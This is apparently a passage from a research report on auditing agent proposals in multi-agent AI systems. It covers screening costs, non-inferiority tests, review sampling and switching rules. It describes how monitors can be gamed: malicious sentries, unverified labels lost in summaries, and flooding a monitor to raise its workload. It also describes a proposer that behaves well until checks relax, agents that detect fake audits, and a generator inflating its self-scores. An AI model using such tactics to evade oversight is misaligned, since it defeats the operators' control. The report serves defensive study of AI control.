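A receiver can run a check that takes little compute on every proposal and a more compute-intensive one on those that look suspicious. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to teams of agents. It first selects the agents with the most influence on the team's communication, which in the experiments were 30% of all agents. Three small language models, called sentries, then check each selected agent's output. If all three pass it, the team uses it. If any sentry flags it, a panel of larger models decides by majority vote.

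If the sentries escalate a share η of the outputs, the average cost of checking an output is roughly:

cost = cost of the screen + η × cost of the panel

Suppose a screen in the running example costs 0.2 units per proposal, recognises 90% of unsafe proposals and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It escalates 180 unsafe and 980 safe proposals, so η is 11.6%. If each escalated proposal then gets a four-unit audit that is always right, the total cost is 2,000 + 4,640 = 6,640 units. The receiver catches 90% of the unsafe proposals for 17% of the cost of full auditing, and it refuses no safe ones. Spending the same budget on full audits of randomly chosen proposals would catch about 17% of the unsafe ones.

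However, the 20 unsafe proposals that pass the screen never reach the second-stage audit, so improving that audit can't catch them. The detection probability can't exceed the share of unsafe proposals the screen flags, and second-stage mistakes lower it further. This is why Anthropic's two-stage classifier for Claude Code, described earlier, missed more dangerous actions than its first stage alone.

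MAS-Shield's results depend on the sentry model that does the screening. In one test on maths problems, a malicious agent in a chain of agents lowered the team's accuracy from 81.7% to 55.7%. MAS-Shield restored accuracy to 74.1% with the smallest sentry tested, which had 4 billion parameters, and to 81.5% with a sentry of 14 billion parameters. Like BRA-Audit's scores, these figures measure correct answers rather than unsafe approvals.

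Three sentries are better than one only to the extent that they miss different things. Wang, Zhou and colleagues calculate that if 30% of the auditors are malicious, the chance that an attacker controls all four sentries in a random draw is below 1%. That calculation leaves out honest sentries that all make the same mistake, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

When no agent was malicious, the sentries alone raised false alarms in 11% to 13% of cases, and the panel reduced this to between 2% and 3%. The whole system added 13.9% to the running time, compared with 48.0% for a majority vote on everything. With malicious agents present, the overhead rose to 25.6%, which is consistent with the sentries escalating more outputs. An attacker could therefore increase the receiver's workload by submitting many suspicious proposals.

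To learn what the screen misses, the receiver has to audit some of the proposals that pass. In the running example, 8,840 pass and 20 of them are unsafe. The sampling formula from nuclear safeguards gives about 1,230 random full audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe proposal. That would bring the total effort to about 11,600 units, still less than a third of full auditing.

### Longer plans and more agents

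Formal verification tries to prove that no possible behaviour of a system breaks a rule. The simplest approach is to examine every possible behaviour. An agent that chooses among five actions at each step has about 10 million possible ten-step plans and about 95 trillion possible 20-step plans. Adding agents has a similar effect. If each agent can be in ten states, three agents have 1,000 combined states and ten agents have 10 billion. Verification tools avoid examining many of these cases one by one, but the number of possible cases still grows exponentially.

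Checking a single finished plan is much easier, since the work usually grows in proportion to the plan's length. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a tool that checks the structure of workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. The tool works only if the workflow is fixed in advance, but language-model agents often choose their next step as they go.

A monitor that runs alongside the agent can handle such plans, and one system in the survey needs only milliseconds per check. But the monitor can't take account of actions the agent hasn't chosen yet, so it might let an agent copy private records into a folder and detect the problem only when the agent tries to share that folder. None of the studies in the survey reports how much time verification adds to a whole task.

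False alarms also accumulate over a plan. If a check wrongly blocks 5% of safe actions, and its errors are independent, a safe plan of 20 actions has only a 36% chance of finishing without a wrongful block. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% raises that chance to 90%. A check accurate enough for single actions may therefore be too disruptive for long tasks.

Even a complete proof is of little use if the rule it proves is wrong. On one benchmark the survey cites, language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. A verifier working from a wrong translation would prove something about the wrong task, just as the program in *Signed but Not Safe* enforced the wrong requirements.

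### When an unverified claim starts to look verified

Partial auditing leaves many claims unchecked, and later agents need to know which ones. In the running example, the policy of 3,000 checks leaves 37,000 of the 40,000 claims unverified. If agents pass these claims along without marking them as unverified, later agents may treat them all as verified.

Hu also ran a controlled test of how much the label "unverified" matters, in which models judged the same risky action and the same claim of authorisation with and without the label. Removing the label raised Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate from 5% to 60% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 9% to 98%. Qwen2.5-14B's approval rate was almost the same when the note said someone had verified the claim as when the label was simply missing. The label did little for some other models. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky actions when nobody claimed authorisation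 and 99% when someone did, even with the claim clearly marked as unverified.

Ordinary processing removes such labels even without an attacker. In Hu's tests, summarisers lost the unverified status in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and models that shortened notes for storage in memory lost it in 36% to 90%. If these losses are independent, a claim that passes through one of the better summarisers and then the best note-shortening model keeps its status 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.64). In the complete chain described earlier, three models approved 57% to 81% of the risky requests.

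A better summariser preserved some wording about verification in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the approval rate for risky requests fell only from 58% to 48% in one model and from 53% to 43% in another. The summariser often put the claim that the action was authorised first and the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. Telling the receiving models to reject unverified authorisation was also unreliable, since some kept approving risky requests while others began to refuse legitimate ones.

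Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim. A program could then copy it from one agent to the next without a language model rewriting it, and the receiver could refuse any claim without a status field. A digital signature would also reveal whether anyone had changed the field on the way. If someone had, the receiver would have to refuse the claim or go back to the source. When Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who altered signed requirements in transit, the system made no unsafe approvals but also completed no tasks.

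## How to test whether fewer checks are as safe

Finding no statistically significant difference in unsafe-approval rates between fewer checks and full auditing does not show that the two policies are equally safe, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Bańka and Chudziak ran 1,000 episodes per policy and found that 0.6% of accepted proposals were unsafe with spot checks and 1.0% with their "full audit". If those were the true rates, an experiment with 1,000 accepted proposals per policy would detect the difference only about 17% of the time.

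The number of accepted proposals needed for each policy is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe-approval rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a rate of 0.6% from a rate of 1.0% takes about 7,800 accepted proposals per policy.

However, a larger sample does not turn a non-significant result into evidence of equivalence. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that a conventional significance test can only give evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, never for it. Researchers often overlook this. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had failed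 to find a difference.

### Setting a margin in advance

A *non-inferiority test* assesses whether a new policy is worse than the old one by less than a stated margin. Medical researchers use it for treatments with some other advantage. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* gives the example of blood thinners that don't require monitoring. In a multi-agent system, the advantage is that the receiver does fewer checks.

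The operator first sets the margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in the unsafe-approval rate. After the experiment, the operator calculates a confidence interval for the increase, and the policy passes if the upper end is below the margin. The table shows how to read some possible results with a margin of 0.5 percentage points.

| 95% interval for the increase (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
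| −0.7 to −0.1 | Fewer checks are safer |
| −0.3 to +0.4 | Any increase is smaller than the margin |
| +0.1 to +0.4 | Fewer checks are less safe, but by less than the margin |
| −0.4 to +0.9 | Inconclusive |
| +0.6 to +1.2 | The increase is larger than the margin |

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) uses similar rules to compare decision-making models. It reports an inconclusive interval as "no difference detected", never as evidence that two methods are alike.

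If both policies really have an unsafe-approval rate of p and the margin is ε, the number of accepted proposals needed for each is about:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / ε²

With p at 1% and ε at 0.5 points, this comes to 4,900. A policy exactly 0.5 points worse would then pass 5% of the time, and an equally safe one would fail 20% of the time. The 95% interval from the table is stricter. With it, the worse policy would pass only 2.5% of the time, but the required sample size rises to about 6,200. Halving the margin quadruples either sample size.

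The right margin depends on how much harm an unsafe approval does. In the running example, replacing full auditing with the 3,000-check policy saves 3.7 units of work per proposal. If an unsafe approval does 1,000 units of harm, an increase of 0.37 percentage points in the rate of unsafe approvals cancels that saving. With a wider margin, a policy could pass the test even though its added harm exceeds the work it saves.

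A convention from medicine would often be too lenient here. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes US Food and Drug Administration guidance under which a new treatment must typically keep at least half of the old one's proven benefit. Suppose full auditing cuts unsafe approvals from 2.0% to 0.2%, and the data prove a reduction of at least 1.5 percentage points. If fewer checks had to keep only half of that reduction, unsafe approvals could rise by 0.75 points to 0.95%, more than four times the rate under full auditing.

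The margin also should not be set by the smallest difference the experiment can detect. Brom's two-point margin for accuracy was set this way, and Brom advises a smaller one where wrong actions do serious harm. With a two-point margin, the unsafe-approval rate could rise from 1% to 3% and still be within the limit.

Bańka and Chudziak did not set a margin. If each policy had produced 1,000 independent accepted proposals, the interval for spot checks compared with their "full audit" would run from about −1.2 to +0.4 points, which would satisfy a margin of 0.5 points. But they also report a rate of 0.2% for what appear to be the same full-audit settings. With that rate, the interval would run from about −0.2 to +1.0 points, and spot checks would not meet the margin.

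These calculations also assume that proposals are independent. In the earlier example, 500 customer records each fed 20 proposals, and a wrong record made all 20 unsafe, so the 10,000 proposals gave no more information about the error rate than 500 independent ones. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which tests a way to keep language-model agents within a policy, also lacked independent samples, because its 90 paired runs repeated the same 15 tasks six times. Four of the six sets of runs failed a non-inferiority test only because their intervals were wider than the margin, and the study concluded that its sample was too small to certify non-inferiority.

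### When no unsafe approvals turn up

The true rate of unsafe approvals can be above zero even when a sample contains none. If the rate were 3/n, a sample of n independent proposals would include no unsafe approvals only about 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the earlier formula for exposing an unreliable agent. *Missing data as data* credits this result, the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Zero unsafe approvals in 1,000 proposals is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000. With one unsafe approval in the sample, that limit rises to about 0.47%.

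Brom uses a closely related formula to calculate how many error-free cases are needed to support an accuracy guarantee. A 95% guarantee takes 58 cases, a 99% guarantee takes 298, and a 99.5% guarantee takes 597. A 99.9% guarantee would take almost 3,000, so a few hundred error-free approvals can't establish that a policy is safe enough for actions where one mistake in a thousand is too many.

### Reviewing what the receiver accepted

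The receiver's own audits can't measure the unsafe-approval rate. Under the 3,000-check policy in the running example, the receiver catches and refuses 15 unsafe proposals but unknowingly approves the other 185, so its records show no unsafe approvals.

The operator could try to estimate the number of unsafe proposals by dividing the number of catches by the detection probability, d. With d = 7.5%, 15 catches give an estimate of 200. But if each unsafe proposal contained two false claims, d would be 15% and the estimate would be only 100. The calculation also leaves out any unsafe proposal whose claims are all true, such as the earlier request to send an auditor a file built from raw invoice rows.

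Someone therefore has to review a random sample of accepted proposals, including those that nobody checked, to find out whether each was safe. This review should go deeper than the receiver's check, for instance by tracing where the data came from and comparing the agent's account with independent records. In the example, reviewing 1,000 accepted proposals would find about 19 unsafe ones and estimate the true unsafe rate of 1.85% to within about 0.8 percentage points.

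A bad policy is more likely to pass the test if reviewers miss unsafe approvals. Suppose the true rate of unsafe approvals is 1.0% with full auditing and 2.0% with fewer checks, and reviewers miss half of them in both groups. They will measure 0.5% and 1.0%, an increase of 0.5 percentage points instead of 1.0. Reviewers should also not know which policy was used to approve a proposal, since they might look harder at one group.

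A language model could do the reviews, with people checking a sample of its judgements to correct for its errors. When unsafe approvals are rare, a small mistake in estimating the model's error rates can change the corrected result a lot. Suppose people estimate from the sample that the model flags 90% of unsafe approvals and 5% of safe ones. If it flags 6.7% of all approvals, the estimated unsafe-approval rate is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. If it really flags 6% of safe approvals, the rate is only 0.8%.

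*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* calculates when using a model as a judge saves human work. It examined 56 pairings of a model that answered exam-style questions and a model that judged the answers. Even under favourable assumptions, only six pairings would have needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

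### Getting more from each review

Reviewers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by using stratified sampling. They take a random sample from each group of accepted proposals and weight the results by group size, as in the earlier test that grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence. This helps only if the groups differ and the reviewers divide their effort sensibly. In that test, to match the precision of 200 labels split in proportion to group size, reviewers would need about 260 labels from a simple random sample, or about 690 split equally among the groups.

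The most efficient split gives each group a number of reviews proportional to:

group size × √[unsafe share × (1 − unsafe share)]

For GPT-5.5, with 200 labels, this would have reduced the typical error only from 2.46 points to 2.41. It can help more when unsafe approvals are rare and concentrated in one group. Suppose a receiver accepts 10,000 proposals, of which 200 are unsafe and 1,000 belong to a riskier group. The table shows the typical error of an estimate from 1,000 reviews.

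| How reviewers divide 1,000 reviews | Riskier group contains 110 of the 200 unsafe approvals | Riskier group contains 180 of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.44 points | 0.44 points |
| In proportion to group size | 0.43 points | 0.41 points |
| Most efficient split | 0.38 points | 0.26 points |

If the riskier group contains 180 of the unsafe approvals, the most efficient split of reviews between the groups needs about 330 reviews to match a simple random sample of 1,000. That split puts almost half of the reviews in the riskier group, which makes up a tenth of the proposals.

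Reviewers do not know in advance what share of each group is unsafe, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* suggests a pilot with ten labels from each group. That is too few for rare events, because if 1% of a group is unsafe, ten reviews will find nothing unsafe about 90% of the time. An operator could use the results of earlier audits instead. Poor guesses about the shares make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as reviewers select randomly within each group.

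Without random selection, the reviews reveal very little about how many accepted proposals are unsafe. If reviewers examine 1,000 of 10,000 accepted proposals and find 20 unsafe, the total could be anything from 20 to 9,020, depending on the 9,000 they did not review. An estimate near 200 is justified only if every proposal in a group had the same chance of selection.

### Reducing the checks in steps

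An operator could use these methods to find out how far it can reduce its checks:

1. Audit everything for a while, and review a random sample of accepted proposals to estimate the unsafe-approval rate.
2. Before seeing further results, set the margin and list the policies to try, from the most checks to the fewest.
3. Randomly assign some proposers to the next policy on the list and keep the others under full auditing. Review accepted proposals from both groups.
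4. Adopt the new policy if it passes the non-inferiority test. If it does not, go back to full auditing and investigate.
5. Return to full auditing whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, and start again.

The operator must compare every policy with full auditing. If it compared each policy with the previous one instead, five successive policies could each add almost 0.5 points and still pass, for a total increase of almost 2.5 points.

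The order of the list also matters. If the operator tests the policies in order and stops at the first failure, it can adopt one that exceeds the margin only if the first such policy on the list passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. If it instead tested every policy and picked the passing one with the fewest checks, each unsafe policy on the list would add another chance of a lucky pass.

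Brom's results show the danger of relying on estimates without a margin for error. In that study, models answer questions and state how confident they are, and software acts on an answer if the confidence is above a threshold. Choosing the lowest threshold at which measured accuracy reached the target failed to meet that target reliably in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, which tries thresholds from the strictest down and stops at the first that fails a statistical test, met it reliably in all 190.

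These guarantees did not always hold under new conditions. On newly collected questions, Learn then Test failed to meet the guarantee in two of six cases. After calibration in English, one model met a 95% accuracy guarantee in only eight of 51 other language settings. When changes in the data over time made the model worse, choosing a new threshold in every period met the guarantee more often. An audit policy that passed with one model may likewise fail with its successor.

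Operators will also want to look at the results before the experiment ends. If they stop as soon as the interval drops below the margin, they are more likely to pass an unsafe policy, because each look is another chance for the interval to fall below the margin by luck. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) audits data labels with confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often someone looks and whenever they stop.

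Each step also takes a lot of work. If a review takes four units of work, reviewing 4,900 accepted proposals under each of two policies takes 39,200 units, almost as much as fully auditing 10,000 proposals. The 3,000-check policy would have to handle about 10,600 further proposals to save that much work, or about 53,000 if a deep review takes five times as much work as a full audit.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) describes a similar reduction in checks while training image generators that partly judged their own work. Without outside checks, one generator scored its own work increasingly highly while its score on an independent benchmark fell by 7.6 points. When outside models checked one image in 16, the generators scored significantly higher than those trained with outside models judging every image. At one in 32, they still passed a non-inferiority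 test. But the generators with fewer checks also trained on some of their own judgements, while the others did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking less.

### Switching rules from factories

Factories have long based how much they inspect a supplier's goods on the supplier's record. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is an international standard for deciding whether to accept a batch of goods by inspecting a sample of it. An inspector starts at a normal level of inspection and changes levels under the rules below, from SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

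| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The inspector refuses two batches out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | A running score for good batches reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | The inspector refuses one batch |
| Tightened to stopping inspection | The inspector refuses five batches |

A producer qualifies for reduced inspection only after a long run of good batches, and loses it after one bad batch. An older American military standard, which SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* summarises, required ten good batches in a row. The 2026 ISO standard also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen batches from qualified producers. That standard applies separately to each producer and production process, so if AI agents were treated the same way, a new model would need its own record of good work before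 its checks could be reduced.

These rules respond to problems but do not show that reduced inspection is non-inferior to checking everything. If an inspector examines 50 proposals in each of ten batches and finds none unsafe, the rule of three still allows an unsafe share of up to 0.6%.

Reduced inspection is also slow to reveal a change. Suppose a receiver examines 20 proposals in each batch of 1,000 and refuses the batch if any of the 20 is unsafe. If the unsafe share rises to 2%, each batch has a 33% chance of triggering the switch, so the switch takes three batches on average, during which about 60 unsafe proposals arrive. An agent that must answer each request at once will already have approved most of those unsafe proposals, whereas a factory can hold a batch until the inspection is finished.

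Unlike a machine, which drifts out of adjustment regardless of the inspection level, a dishonest proposer could behave well until the receiver relaxes its checks, then start submitting unsafe proposals. Keeping the current level of checking secret would make this harder, but a receiver that relies on deterrence needs proposers to know that audits are likely.

### Separating the three effects

A policy can pass a non-inferiority test because of interception, deterrence or the acceptance rule. To find out which, experimenters have to vary all three independently. They can announce audits or not, carry them out or not, and use a lenient or a strict acceptance rule, which makes eight combinations.

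The table shows what five of them might produce in the running example if the receiver uses the 3,000-check policy when it audits, an announcement halves the number of unsafe proposals, and half of them lack a typed claim that the strict rule requires.

| Audits announced | Audits carried out | Acceptance rule | Unsafe proposals submitted | Unsafe approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Lenient | 200 | 200 |
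| No | Yes | Lenient | 200 | 185 |
| Yes | No | Lenient | 100 | 100 |
| No | No | Strict | 200 | 100 |
| Yes | Yes | Strict | 100 | 46 |

An experimenter can measure deterrence by announcing audits that never happen, because nothing can be intercepted. Secret audits measure interception, since proposers have no reason to change their behaviour. The announcement and the strict rule each reduce unsafe approvals to 100, so the experimenter must also record how many unsafe proposals arrived to tell the two effects apart. Only the announcement reduced that number here, although a strict rule could also change what proposers submit.

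The experiment also needs the group with no audits, no announcement and a lenient rule to show how often proposers submit unsafe proposals when little deters them. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that a study may find no difference because it could not have detected one. If proposers rarely submit anything unsafe, every audit policy will look equally good. Bańka and Chudziak report that in their basic setup, fewer than 1% of accepted proposals were unsafe at every audit rate, including zero. Their acceptance rule required typed claims for most unaudited proposals, so it may have kept unsafe proposals out, or proposers may have submitted few of them. They do not report a group with announced audits that never took place.

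Several further controls would help to interpret the results:

- An announcement of audits without penalties shows whether proposers respond to the threat or simply to a reminder of the rules.
- Different announced audit rates and penalties show whether unsafe proposals fall where the deterrence condition, d ≥ V/(V + L), predicts.
- A program that submits a fixed share of unsafe proposals whatever the policy gives a direct measurement of interception.

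Fake audit announcements work only while proposers believe them. An agent that remembers earlier rounds may notice that nobody ever audits it, so each trial should start with a fresh copy. Announcements are not enough to test agents that learn from penalties during training, so the experimenter would have to train some copies with audits and others without, then switch the audits off and compare how many unsafe proposals each group submits.

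Detecting a fall in unsafe submissions from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 proposals with the announcement and as many without it, if the proposals are independent. The experimenter should assign each agent to only one condition, because an agent that sees both may respond to the average of the two. Proposals from one agent tend to resemble each other, so the experiment needs many agents as well as many proposals. Copies of a single model may all respond in the same way, in which case the experimenter would learn little about other models by adding more copies.
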